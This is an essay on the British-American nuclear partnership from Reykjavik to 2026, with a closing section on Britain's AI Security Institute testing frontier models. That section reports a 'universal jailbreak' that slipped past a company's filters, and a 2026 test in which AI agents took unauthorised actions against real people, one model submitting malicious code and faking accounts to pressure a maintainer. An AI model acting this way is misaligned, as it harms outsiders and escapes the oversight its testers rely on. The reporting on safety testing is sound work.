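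The dates support that conclusion. On 16 October John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor as national security adviser, urged Reagan to stop talking about eliminating all nuclear weapons and speak only of ballistic missiles. Thatcher's telephone call may have influenced this advice a little, since Poindexter argued that neither the military nor the allies would support the wider goal. But Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany had similar objections, and the White House thought the Europeans were coordinating their complaints. By the time Thatcher reached Camp David, the Americans had retreated from the most radical version of the idea.

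The Reagan administration had not retreated from the proposal that threatened Trident, which was to eliminate ballistic missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for guidance on 27 October, according to Poindexter in *Guidance for Post-Reykjavik Follow-up Activities*. Reagan signed the directive on 3 November, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes. It ordered a plan for a world without ballistic missiles by 1996. If Thatcher had changed his policy on 15 November, the planning should have stopped or at least slowed, but it did neither. The Chiefs sent Reagan a first report on 5 December and briefed him on 19 December, State Department records show. Keel, Poindexter's temporary replacement, then told them in a memorandum, *Initial JCS Report on Eliminating Ballistic Missiles*, that Reagan had approved their assumptions and methods.

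The Chiefs' final report did far more damage to the plan. They found that the United States could abolish its ballistic missiles by 1996 only by accepting either more risk or more cost. Avoiding the extra risk would cost about $390 billion more than the existing budget, including money for additional bombers, air defences and conventional forces. They also thought the Soviet Union was extremely unlikely to agree. They recommended deferring the goal and pursuing the 50 per cent cut first. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, passed this on to Reagan in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles* (Carlucci) and advised him to take no further action unless Moscow showed interest.

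Two members of Carlucci's staff, Brooks and Linhard, had suggested this course to him in a memorandum, *JCS Response to NSDD–250*, which a Reagan Library file list dates to 31 March 1987. They wanted to "quietly close the door" on the subject, partly to avoid headlines saying that the military had made Reagan back down. Their reasons included the cost and the lack of Soviet interest. Another was that the president had "already agreed with Mrs. Thatcher" to put the 50 per cent cut first.

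This private advice is good evidence that Thatcher had some influence, because the officials who gave it had no need to flatter her. But her agreement with Reagan was only one of their reasons, and the others would probably have been enough without it. Carlucci later recalled that whenever Reagan talked of eliminating nuclear weapons, he would tell the president "You have to deal with Margaret on that", and that it always worked. Thatcher had given Reagan's more cautious advisers another argument, as she had given Shultz one in 1984. Without her, Reagan might have kept promoting the ten-year goal in public for some months longer, but it is hard to believe that Congress would have paid for it or that Gorbachev would have accepted it.

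The nuclear partnership gave Thatcher an urgent reason to object, because without American Tridents Britain would have had no successor to Polaris. But it had not given her early warning of the proposal. Her leverage was mostly political. Powell had warned in his note that the plan could bring to power European governments that would expel American bases, and Reagan wanted her support as the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was breaking. At the press conference she said she believed implicitly in his "total integrity", and Nancy Reagan thanked her through the British ambassador the next day.

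## British choices after the Cold War, 1991 to 2026

In 1992 the US Congress halted nuclear testing in Nevada. The halt ended British tests as well, although both governments had wanted to continue.

### Congress stops the tests

In December 1991 a Foreign Office minister, Douglas Hogg, told the Commons that the Americans shared Britain's view that nuclear testing would "remain essential" for the foreseeable future (Hansard). That was true of President George H. W. Bush's administration, but Congress was turning against testing. Gorbachev had announced a halt to Soviet tests that October, France announced its own in April 1992, and members of both American parties wanted the United States to respond.

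Britain lobbied against the bill through its embassy in Washington, which talked regularly to congressional staff and wrote in August 1992 to its three Senate sponsors, Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, as Hogg later confirmed in Hansard. The Senate passed the bill by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. Bush signed it because he was facing an election and the sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for a huge particle accelerator in Texas. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that Bush ignored the British lobbying and that Britain, "dependent on the US test site, had no say".

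The law halted all tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996, of which Britain could have three, and none after that unless another country tested. Britain already had one test, called Icecap, almost ready. According to von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), it would have shown whether the cold of space affected a British missile warhead. Engineers had drilled a hole 1,600 feet deep and hung a rack of instruments in a tower above it. Britain never carried out the test.

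Ministers openly disagreed with the halt. In October 1992 Baroness Trumpington told the Lords that Britain would not declare a moratorium and still wanted a small testing programme, but that testing was "not practicable" while the Americans could not test (Hansard).

Congress's decision to stop nuclear tests on American soil is the plainest case since 1958 of an American decision ending a British nuclear programme. It differs slightly from subordination as defined at the start, because Britain had nothing to refuse, so nobody in London decided that refusing was too risky. The Americans had needed British consent to a three-way treaty during the talks of 1977 to 1980, but Congress could stop the tests without anyone's consent.

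### Lobbying Clinton

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 and had to decide what to do when the nine-month pause in nuclear testing ran out. In a memorandum that February, released by the Clinton Library (1993), the State Department warned him that John Major, the prime minister, would want a promise of consultation before any decision on testing.

Britain looked well placed to get its tests. Graham (2021), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, recalls that every national security agency at first supported using the 15 tests the law allowed. Thomas Graham, then acting director of ACDA, the American arms control agency, opposed them almost alone. The British Ministry of Defence and weapons scientists worked closely with their counterparts in the Pentagon and the American laboratories, according to UNIDIR. Keohane thought this method served small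 allies best.

The method failed because Britain's American friends lost the argument over nuclear testing. The new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, refused to approve the tests until she had heard both sides. James Schlesinger, who had kept the British waiting over Poseidon 20 years earlier, told her meeting that Britain should be able to test and that the United States might as well test too. Graham argued that new tests would wreck the chances of making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanent in 1995. O'Leary decided that American warheads were safe and reliable without more tests.

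Graham thought that neither Congress nor the American laboratories would have accepted tests held only for Britain's benefit. Supporters of the moratorium also gave Britain a financial reason not to lobby against it, by working on a bill to charge Britain the full cost of its tests, including cleanup.

The Independent reported in *Clinton to extend ban on nuclear testing* that by the end of June Clinton was choosing between a reduced series of nine tests, three of them British, and two versions of a longer halt. He extended the halt on 3 July. Britain had been able to put its case, and the American plans had reserved three tests for it, but it got none of them.

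### From the halt to the treaty

Ten days later the defence minister Jonathan Aitken told the Commons that Britain had no plans to test anywhere except Nevada, where there was "no possibility" of testing during the American moratorium (Hansard). He also doubted that a comprehensive ban would stop a determined country from making a crude bomb.

China tested a nuclear bomb on 5 October 1993. Under Clinton's policy, that could have reopened the Nevada test site, but his advisers unanimously preferred to keep the halt on testing. Frank von Hippel, who had just joined the White House staff, had warned them that if the United States resumed testing, Britain would too, "with our permission".

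Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. Britain and France wanted an exemption for safety tests in exceptional circumstances. They argued that the United States and Russia could retire a doubtful type of warhead because they had others, whereas smaller nuclear powers could not. The United States, Russia, China and the countries without nuclear weapons opposed the exemption. Britain withdrew it on 6 April 1995, just before the conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September it followed the United States and France in accepting a ban on explosions of any size, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

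Britain signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. The American halt to testing had removed its main reason to hold out. Britain could not test anyway, so it gave up little by promising not to, and the test ban would at least restrain others. But the halt did not force Britain to sign, and the wish to make the NPT permanent would have put pressure on any British government.

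With its own test site, Britain might have resumed testing as France did. France also stopped testing in 1992, but in 1995 President Jacques Chirac ordered a final series in the Pacific, and France carried out six explosions before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Britain also signed. Britain had to finish its Trident warhead without the tests it had planned.

Britain and France ratified the nuclear test ban treaty together on 6 April 1998, the first nuclear-weapon states to do so, as the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1998) records. The US Senate rejected the treaty the next year. Britain, which had lobbied Washington to keep testing, has therefore made a firmer commitment against nuclear tests than the United States has.

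### Iraq and Blair's conditions

Tony Blair had much more choice over Iraq. According to a Cabinet Office paper of July 2002, he had told President George W. Bush that April that Britain would support military action to remove Saddam Hussein, on certain conditions. The two governments first had to try to build a coalition and win over public opinion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict had to be quiet, and UN weapons inspections had to have run their course. Blair weakened these conditions on 28 July by opening a private note to Bush with "I will be with you, whatever".

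Britain made further requests over the following months, and Washington met some of them.

| What Britain wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Take the dispute to the United Nations | Bush did so in September 2002, and the Security Council sent inspectors back in November |
| Let the inspections run their course | The invasion began in March 2003, while the inspectors were asking for more time |
| A second UN resolution before using force | Bush backed the attempt, but Britain gave up for lack of votes |
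| Progress between Israel and the Palestinians | Bush agreed to publish a peace plan, but the violence continued |
| A central role for the UN after the war | The UN got a limited role, and the United States and Britain governed as occupying powers |

Bush's decision to go to the UN is the most plausible example of British influence. Vice President Dick Cheney opposed it and Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, supported it. Blair strengthened Powell's side, much as Thatcher had strengthened Shultz's over missile defence. But American forces would not be ready to invade until early 2003, so Bush lost little time by agreeing. Blair helped get the United States to go through the UN first, but he did not change whether or when the war happened.

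The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, examined the government's papers and questioned ministers and officials. Its 2016 report found that Blair had overestimated his influence over American decisions on Iraq. It also found that the government had worried that giving Washington less than full support would damage vital areas of cooperation.

Those areas could include nuclear weapons, but they could equally mean intelligence and the campaign against al-Qaeda. The Inquiry did not conclude that fear for Trident decided the matter, and it doubted that a refusal would have done lasting harm to the relationship. On 11 March 2003 the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said publicly that the United States could invade without British troops. Blair went ahead anyway. He believed that Saddam was dangerous and that Britain should not leave the Americans to act alone, so his decision,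 like Churchill's consent in 1945, looks more like agreement than obedience.

Critics of the nuclear partnership often claim that Britain cannot have an independent foreign policy while it relies on American nuclear technology. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament makes this argument in an article for Declassified UK, where it also recalls Blair's willingness to pay a "blood price" for the special relationship. The article describes the technical dependence in some detail, but it offers no document or testimony showing that anyone used it as a threat, over Iraq or anything else, or that a minister gave way because of it.

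### Parliament and Syria

Ten years later Britain refused to join a planned American strike on Syria. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and President Barack Obama prepared to strike the Syrian government's forces. David Cameron, the prime minister, wanted to join him. On 29 August the Commons, where many MPs had Iraq in mind, defeated Cameron's motion by 285 votes to 272, and he announced that Britain would stay out. Wilson had also kept British troops out of an American war, in Vietnam, but this time Parliament stopped a government that wanted to take part.

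Two days after the Commons vote, Obama said he would ask Congress for authority before attacking. He later named the British vote as one of several reasons for his hesitation. He never ordered the strikes, because Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The Commons may well have affected American policy more by refusing than Blair did by joining in. This was not influence in the sense used here, since MPs were not trying to advise Obama. It also had nothing to do with warheads, because Obama was worried about acting without allies or public support.

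The timing of two British decisions allows a rough test of whether nuclear supply makes Britain compliant. The Mutual Defence Agreement's provisions on materials and equipment came up for renewal at the end of 2004 and again at the end of 2014. The Iraq decision and the Syria vote each came less than two years before one of those deadlines. If fear of losing supply were decisive, Britain should have sided with Washington both times. It joined the invasion of Iraq, but Parliament voted against military action in Syria, and Obama renewed the agreement in 2014 anyway. Two cases cannot prove much, but these do not support the idea that an approaching renewal made Britain comply.

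### A nuclear agreement without an end date

The July 2024 amendment permanently removed these deadlines. Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* suggests that the Biden administration believed the political relationship was stable and may have wanted to protect allies from the uncertainty of a second Trump presidency. The second motive is a guess, though a reasonable one given the date.

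Under the old terms, a president could have ended the transfer of materials and equipment by letting the deadline pass. An American official, Springsteen, included this in his list of ways to punish Heath in 1973. A president who wants to end these transfers must now act openly against an ally, which is politically harder. Washington has also lost a regular opportunity to ask for something in return for renewal.

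Britain also gave up the renewals, which had given British critics a date to organise around. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had been planning to challenge the one due in 2024. Without a renewal date, a future government that wanted better terms, or wanted to leave, would have to raise the issue itself.

The amendment did much less to prevent the kinds of pressure Washington has actually used. The Americans withheld warhead information after 1963 and stalled over Poseidon in 1973 without needing to end the agreement, and they could do both again. The amendment also did not change the separate Polaris treaty, which covers the missiles themselves.

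A permanent agreement also cannot make Congress fund anything. Britain is developing a new warhead in parallel with the American W93, and the two will share some parts. In 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to members of Congress urging them to fund the W93. Congress did fund it, though the American navy wanted the warhead too. As in 1992, an important part of Britain's nuclear programme depended on a vote in Congress that Britain could only lobby to influence.

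Britain has also become dependent in another way. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft, which can carry American nuclear bombs as part of a NATO mission. The United States will keep control of the bombs, so the RAF could not use them without the president's consent. The same was true of the American weapons that RAF bombers carried in 1958.

### Caribbean intelligence and bases for Iran

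Britain has continued to disagree with Washington since the amendment. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean, because American forces were attacking such boats and British officials thought the attacks illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If the report was true, Britain withheld intelligence even though it relies on the United States for intelligence almost as heavily as it does for missiles.

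President Trump made a more direct request in July 2026, when he sought to use British bases for attacks in the war with Iran. Andy Burnham was about to replace Keir Starmer as prime minister. Trump had threatened to hit Iran's civilian infrastructure, and Burnham said he planned to be "upfront" with him, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026).

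Within days Burnham agreed to let American forces use the bases for selected operations (i24NEWS, *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran*, 2026). He continued Starmer's policy of treating the permitted strikes as "defensive" and not as joining the war (The Jerusalem Post, *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*). Thatcher had insisted on a similar justification before American bombers left England for Libya in 1986.

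Burnham complied in part, and the press reports give no sign that Trump threatened Britain's nuclear supply to get his agreement. They also don't show what Burnham would have done without American pressure, so there is no good basis yet for calling the decision subordination. Britain's leverage was its territory. *The US-UK Nuclear Relationship*, an undergraduate thesis (Kahan 2017), argues that access to Diego Garcia is worth considerably more to the United States than any money it saves through nuclear cooperation. Burnham could limit his consent because the Americans wanted to fly from British bases. How much the limit restrained them depends on who decided which strikes were defensive, and on whether Washington could launch the other strikes from elsewhere.

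## How historians' judgements have changed

Almost everything known about Burnham's decision on the bases comes from press reports. The first people to write about Macmillan and Kennedy did not have much better sources. British government files normally stayed closed for thirty years, so these writers relied on newspapers, interviews and the recollections of people who had been there. Historians have since revised many of their judgements, mostly because files have opened, but not all in the same direction.

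### Memoirs and early histories

Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, who had both worked for Kennedy, published their accounts in 1965. Hopkins and Young note that both men sensed Macmillan had real influence in the White House. The two aides had watched Kennedy and Macmillan closely, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they could judge the warmth of the friendship more easily than what Kennedy would have done without it.

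Macmillan's recollections have the same weakness, and grief probably made it worse. His official biographer, Alistair Horne, who visited him regularly from 1979, described his home as a house of ghosts. The rocking chair from Kennedy's 1963 visit still stood in the library. Ashton adds that Macmillan and Kennedy's widow corresponded until Macmillan died.

People who had worked on the wartime bomb disagreed about what Britain had contributed to it. *Crucial?* (2022) quotes one verdict that the "technical and engineering contribution" was "practically nil", which few of the British scientists at Los Alamos would have accepted.

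John Baylis, who has written about the partnership since the 1980s, has made the best-known case that it served both countries. Britain got weapon designs and missiles for far less than it would have cost to develop them. The United States got bases, raw materials, intelligence and a second Western nuclear force pledged to NATO. The two governments kept the exchange going for more than sixty years, through changes of governing party and several bad quarrels, and would hardly have done so if either had thought it was losing out.

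But a bargain can benefit both sides and still leave one subordinate to the other. Morrow would expect an alliance to last when the weaker state trades autonomy for security, so durability is not evidence of influence. Baylis has since moved some way towards his critics. In *Sharing Nuclear Secrets*, Baylis and Eames (2023) focus on how far the two governments trusted each other, and stress the alliance's fragility as well as its durability. They describe trust breaking down after 1945, recovering between 1956 and 1958, and coming under strain again in a period that included the Skybolt crisis.

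This version is harder to refute, because quarrels between the two governments no longer count against it. Trust also matters a great deal when neither side can enforce an agreement in court. But this version is better at explaining why Washington kept supplying Britain than at showing whether British advice ever changed American policy.

### The files open

By the early 1990s historians could read what British officials had written to one another in Macmillan's time. Ian Clark's *Nuclear diplomacy and the special relationship* (1994) used newly declassified papers to examine the years from 1957 to 1962, including British plans for targeting the Soviet Union and the cancellation of Blue Streak. Such papers recorded the suspicion and haggling that communiqués left out, which weakened the idea that friendship had settled everything. After the United States released Neustadt's report on Skybolt,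 it was also much harder to treat that crisis as simply an American plot.

Hopkins and Young observed in 2005 that historians writing about the 1940s and early 1950s overwhelmingly described a strong partnership, while those writing about Suez and later years were much more sceptical. Part of the reason must be that Britain really had become weaker by then. But some historians, including John Charmley, then extended the scepticism to the wartime alliance and asked whether it had been a mistake. They were reacting to what happened to Britain in the 1960s at least as much as to new papers about the war.

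By 1998 Alex Danchev was calling the special relationship a will-o'-the-wisp. *Consorting with deluded Belgians*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education (1998), quoted Thatcher's "It is special. It just is. And that's that" and remarked that those who insisted most on the relationship were often the least willing to examine it.

### Ashton's "irony of interdependence"

Ashton's 2002 book on Kennedy and Macmillan offered a more precise explanation for British disappointment. In Ruane's summary, Kennedy's officials pictured interdependence as an American truck pulling a trailer carrying Britain and the rest of NATO. The British thought they were pooling their efforts as partners. Because both governments used the same word, they could sign the same declaration while expecting different things.

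According to the thesis, Macmillan reacted so fiercely over Skybolt because he already had other grievances against the United States. In the Congo, Britain quietly favoured the breakaway province of Katanga, where British firms had investments. The United States backed the UN force that ended the secession in December 1962, the same month as the Nassau meeting. In Yemen, Washington pressed London to recognise a revolutionary government allied to President Nasser of Egypt, whom British ministers saw as their real enemy in the region. The nuclear partnership did not help Britain on either question.

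But Macmillan may have fully understood the difference in meaning. A weaker partner often does better with a vague word than with a clear one. At Nassau he secured a promise of missiles, with an escape clause that each government could interpret as it liked.

Ashton argues that the vagueness did harm because the British did not see how far they relied on the United States, and the Americans never really grasped how much the appearance of independence mattered to the British. The Nassau minutes support his point about the Americans, since Kennedy admitted there that he had not foreseen the British reaction. Ashton still counts the test ban among the "few tangible dividends" of Macmillan's policy, and he rejects both the "glib dismissal" of the special relationship and the rosy version of it. But his evidence comes mainly from three years and two unusually friendly leaders, so it cannot settle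 what happened under Wilson or Thatcher.

### Growing dependence and the price of Trident

Other historians have paid more attention to the equipment. Stoddart describes how the Polaris agreement extended the 1958 arrangements from warheads and materials to missiles. A student essay, *The British Nuclear Program and the United States* (Barry, 2017), contrasts Edward Spiers, who stressed interdependence in 1981, with Andrew Priest and Andrew Scott, who later stressed dependence. Priest's 2005 article on Polaris is titled *In American Hands*.

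The argument that Britain grew more dependent on the United States is that each purchase was sensible but made the next one harder to avoid. For Polaris, Britain bought the launching system, the fire control, parts of the navigation system and even the high-stress steel for the submarines' hulls. Lord Carrington, who had run the Admiralty, wanted to buy every part of the weapon system that the Americans would sell. The minister of technology tried to give British firms the work on spare parts, but it went to American firms, which were cheaper and more punctual.

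By 1981 Britain could hardly choose its own missile. Doyle's *The United States Sale of Trident to Britain* explains that the Thatcher government had already agreed to buy the C4, the first Trident missile, when Reagan took office and considered replacing it with the larger D5. Britain had to wait for his decision. If it kept the C4 after the Americans retired theirs, it would have to maintain the missile alone, and Chevaline had shown how expensive that could be.

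The best objection to the view that nuclear dependence made Britain subordinate is that it did not stop Wilson from keeping out of Vietnam, or Heath from refusing Kissinger in October 1973. To answer it, historians needed a case in which Washington had used the supply of weapons to get British concessions on something else. Doyle found two such cases in the Trident negotiations after the files opened, thirty years after the talks.

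In 1980 Carter's negotiator, David Aaron, told the British that they might have to contribute anything from $100 million to $400 million to the missile's development, depending on how many requests they met from Robert Komer, a senior Pentagon official. Reagan's negotiators were blunter. The chief British negotiator, Robert Wade-Gery, had prepared arguments about the morality of supplying the missile, but recalled that the Americans only wanted to know what Britain would pay and "what are you going to do in return?"

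| Deal | What Washington wanted | What Britain agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, Trident C4 | A promise to spend the savings on conventional forces | A weaker promise |
| 1980, Trident C4 | A larger American base on Diego Garcia | The larger base |
| 1980, Trident C4 | About $200 million in cash, and British crews for Rapier air-defence missiles | A 5 per cent levy, about $100 million, and the crews |
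| 1982, Trident D5 | Britain to keep the carrier *Invincible* | Keeping two assault ships instead |
| 1982, Trident D5 | British combat troops to stay in Belize for five more years | Training for Belize's own forces |

The two governments agreed not to mention Diego Garcia or the ships when they announced the deals. Without the files, earlier historians, including Baylis, Alan Dobson and John Dumbrell, had made the talks sound friendlier and easier than they were. In a 2006 white paper, the British government still said that the United States had "never sought to exploit" the supply of weapons to influence British foreign policy. Doyle rightly calls this "demonstrably untrue".

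It is less clear that Washington changed British policy much. Ministers had already decided to keep the two assault ships, so promising to do so required no change of policy. Wilson's government had allowed an earlier expansion on Diego Garcia, and Doyle does not show that Thatcher's would have refused this one without Trident. She also says the terms were not onerous, and she rejects the choice between calling Britain dependent and calling it independent. The files show that the Americans wanted something in return for their help, an arrangement closer to a commercial bargain than to subordination.

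### The official history and after

Jones (2017) wrote *The official history of the UK strategic nuclear deterrent. Volume I* with full access to the British records from 1945 to 1964. The second volume continues to 1970 and begins with a Labour government that openly questioned whether the deterrent was independent. Greenberg (2018), reviewing both volumes, finds in them a stronger Britain than Stoddart or Priest suggest. A force that could destroy Soviet targets without American help made Britain a "second centre of decision", which gave it some political leverage over Washington as well as standing in the world.

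Greenberg's main example is Skybolt. He argues that the Americans gave technical reasons for cancelling the missile but really wanted to end the British deterrent, and that Macmillan realised this. The American papers do not support such a simple account. McNamara was already worried about the missile's cost and usefulness in December 1961, and Neustadt found more confusion than conspiracy. The terms Macmillan won at Nassau are better evidence of British leverage than the supposed plot. The official history so far stops in 1970, before Chevaline, Trident and Iraq, so even with his remarkable access to the files, Jones covers less than half of the partnership's history.

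Documents that historians have examined since 2020 mostly make Britain look less independent. Jones's later work on the Murphy–Dean Agreement showed how many RAF bombers needed the president's consent in 1958, and Moore has found that the British nuclear tests of the early 1960s had a mainly political purpose.

### Scientists and officials

Some historians think too much attention goes to presidents and prime ministers. Baylis has argued that an informal coalition of scientists, officers and intelligence officials did much to shape the 1958 agreement. *Stalking Horses*, an article on civil nuclear relations from 1946 to 1956, finds that after the *modus vivendi* of 1948 specialists took over from political leaders in working out the substance of cooperation. If such people kept the exchange going whoever was in office, that would explain how it survived Heath and Kissinger, and it would make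 summits a poor guide to how well the partnership was working.

But the scientists could exchange only what a president had authorised. Presidents issued no new authorisations between about 1965 and 1971, and the joint working groups either became less active or kept to work already authorised. Nonproarchive argues that politics still drives the cooperation more than technical need does. The experts did not always get on, either. British scientists at Harwell, the atomic research centre, complained in the 1950s that American secrecy created a "very frigid and unpromising" atmosphere. Lord Cherwell, by then Churchill's paymaster-general, protested that Britain had delayed its own programme to please Washington and got very little in return. American companies and laboratories were also competing with British ones to sell reactors.

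A defender of the thesis can reply that politicians set the limits while experts decided how much to do within them, and that the experts' contacts made it easier to start again when the limits widened. This reply seems fair. On this account, the scientists were important to the partnership's survival but not independent of high policy. It does not settle whether they ever changed an American decision outside their own field.

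### Why the dispute continues

Historians still lack many of the papers they need. The main British file on the Libyan raid is closed, and they know much of what they do about Iraq only because of the Chilcot inquiry. Some important exchanges may never have reached a file. Kissinger once remarked that the two governments had often settled crucial matters through understandings never put into a formal document. A president may also have dropped an idea because he knew London would object, which would leave no record either.

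The people involved are unreliable witnesses. They exaggerate their own importance, and their recollections can conflict with written agreements. In 1983 McNamara doubted that Britain had ever been understood to have a veto, although the 1958 missile agreement had made any launch of the Thors a joint decision. Marsh (2025), in *Public faces of the Anglo-American special relationship*, argues that British and American officials produce the partnership's public image together to influence opinion, so a warm communiqué is not independent evidence. Officials could also hide what they had agreed, as their silence about Diego Garcia shows.

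Opinion polls are little help in judging British influence. *Beyond Essential* (Marsh, 2020) cites a 2010 poll in which 85 per cent of respondents thought Britain had little or no influence on American policies, but that measures how people felt after Iraq. Counting how often the two countries vote together at the United Nations would not settle the question either, since agreement could come from shared interests, fear or successful British persuasion. A useful study would have to compare Britain before and after 1958 with a similar ally that had no nuclear partnership with the United States. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the missiles from those of Suez, the sterling crises and the end of empire.

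The historians are also partly answering different questions. Baylis asks why the partnership lasted, Stoddart and Priest ask what Britain relied on, and Ashton asks what each government expected. All of them could be right. They disagree directly only about whether relying on American weapons made Britain comply with American wishes on other matters, and some historians write about this more confidently than the evidence justifies.

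### France without the British arrangement

France built its own warheads, missiles and submarines, so de Gaulle had none of Macmillan's reasons to protect an American supply. Erin Mahan's book on Kennedy and de Gaulle, which Ruane reviewed alongside Ashton's, concludes that de Gaulle had "less power, but more skill" and "battled Kennedy to a standstill".

The record from 1961 to 1963 largely supports Mahan. De Gaulle opposed Kennedy's plan for NATO to meet a Soviet attack with conventional forces first. He called the multilateral nuclear force a "nuclear farce" and refused to take part. France also refused to buy American arms to offset the cost of American troops in Europe, as West Germany did. De Gaulle and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, tacitly agreed that West Germany would oppose the test ban and France would block a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. Kennedy's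 officials talked of withdrawing troops from Europe in retaliation, but containing the Soviet Union always mattered more to them.

France therefore had more autonomy than Britain, but whether it had less influence depends on the kind of influence. De Gaulle was good at stopping American plans that needed French cooperation, but he did much less to shape what the United States proposed. Macmillan helped to revive the test-ban talks, while de Gaulle stayed out of the treaty and kept testing. De Gaulle's power to obstruct also had limits, as NATO adopted the strategy he disliked in 1967, the year after he took France out of its military command.

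According to Mahan, de Gaulle cared about national control of the finished weapon, however France obtained it, and did not object to American help as such. Washington offered him nuclear assistance more than once, on condition that the French force join a multilateral one, and he refused each time. Macmillan was more compliant and, on that occasion, got the better deal. At Nassau he accepted a vaguer version of the same condition and got the missiles, and the multilateral force never came into being.

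France differed from Britain in other ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the nuclear tie. France was already in the European Economic Community and could keep Britain out. It also held surplus dollars, and Kennedy suspected that de Gaulle might exchange them for gold to force a change in NATO policy. Britain needed American support for the pound. Even if France's submarines had carried American missiles and Britain's had not, de Gaulle might have acted almost as freely as he did, and Macmillan almost as cautiously.

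France eventually received American nuclear help despite having refused American terms. In the 1970s the United States began secretly advising the French on their missiles and warheads, although France had left NATO's military command and never signed the test-ban treaty.

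## Britain's access to American frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Britain gets American missiles and warhead information under treaties, but it gets early access to frontier AI models, the most capable at any given time, because the companies that build them choose to provide it. Most of those companies are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company.

Britain's arrangement for access dates from the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Sunak had just founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do Britain's share of the testing. It became the AI Security Institute in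 2025.

It is hard to show that Bletchley changed American policy. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American safety institute while in London for the summit. The British plans may therefore have affected the timing, but Washington was already moving in the same direction.

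*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could give it one. The companies were slow at first to keep their promise to let AISI test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the leading ones had still not done so.

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together. They planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and discussed exchanging staff. The agreement was not legally binding, but the institutes soon acted on it. In June Anthropic gave Britain's AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and AISI shared its findings with the American institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of the same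 model and OpenAI's o1.

### What testing changed at the companies

The best evidence that AISI's work made a difference comes from the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said AISI had spent months trying to get round the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping people make biological weapons. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules.

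Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. The British and American institutes had found, among other flaws, a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. It disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary testing worked, and their own testers might have found some of these flaws eventually. But the companies' descriptions are specific, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own defences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, say AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in total before release. None of these accounts describes a company cancelling or postponing a model because of what AISI found.

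Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) see more than an ordinary customer does. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they work under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters switched off and access to the open internet, to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. A test went badly wrong on 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise set for several models, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the problem within about an hour.

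In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that Anthropic did its own analysis of why the model behaved this way. The episode embarrassed AISI, which had to tighten its security. It also gave Anthropic evidence about its model that a more cautious test would probably have missed.

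None of this is influence as defined at the start, because it changed what companies did, not what Washington did. AISI's role is closest to shaping technical detail. It does, however, have more money than its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Several other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

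### Paris and the missing AI bill

In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. About sixty countries signed a declaration calling for AI to be inclusive and sustainable, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation.

The British government said that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that Downing Street did not know why the United States had refused to sign. The British explanation is credible, though it may be incomplete. The declaration contained much less about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley one, and many safety researchers were disappointed with it. Britain did sign separate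 statements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

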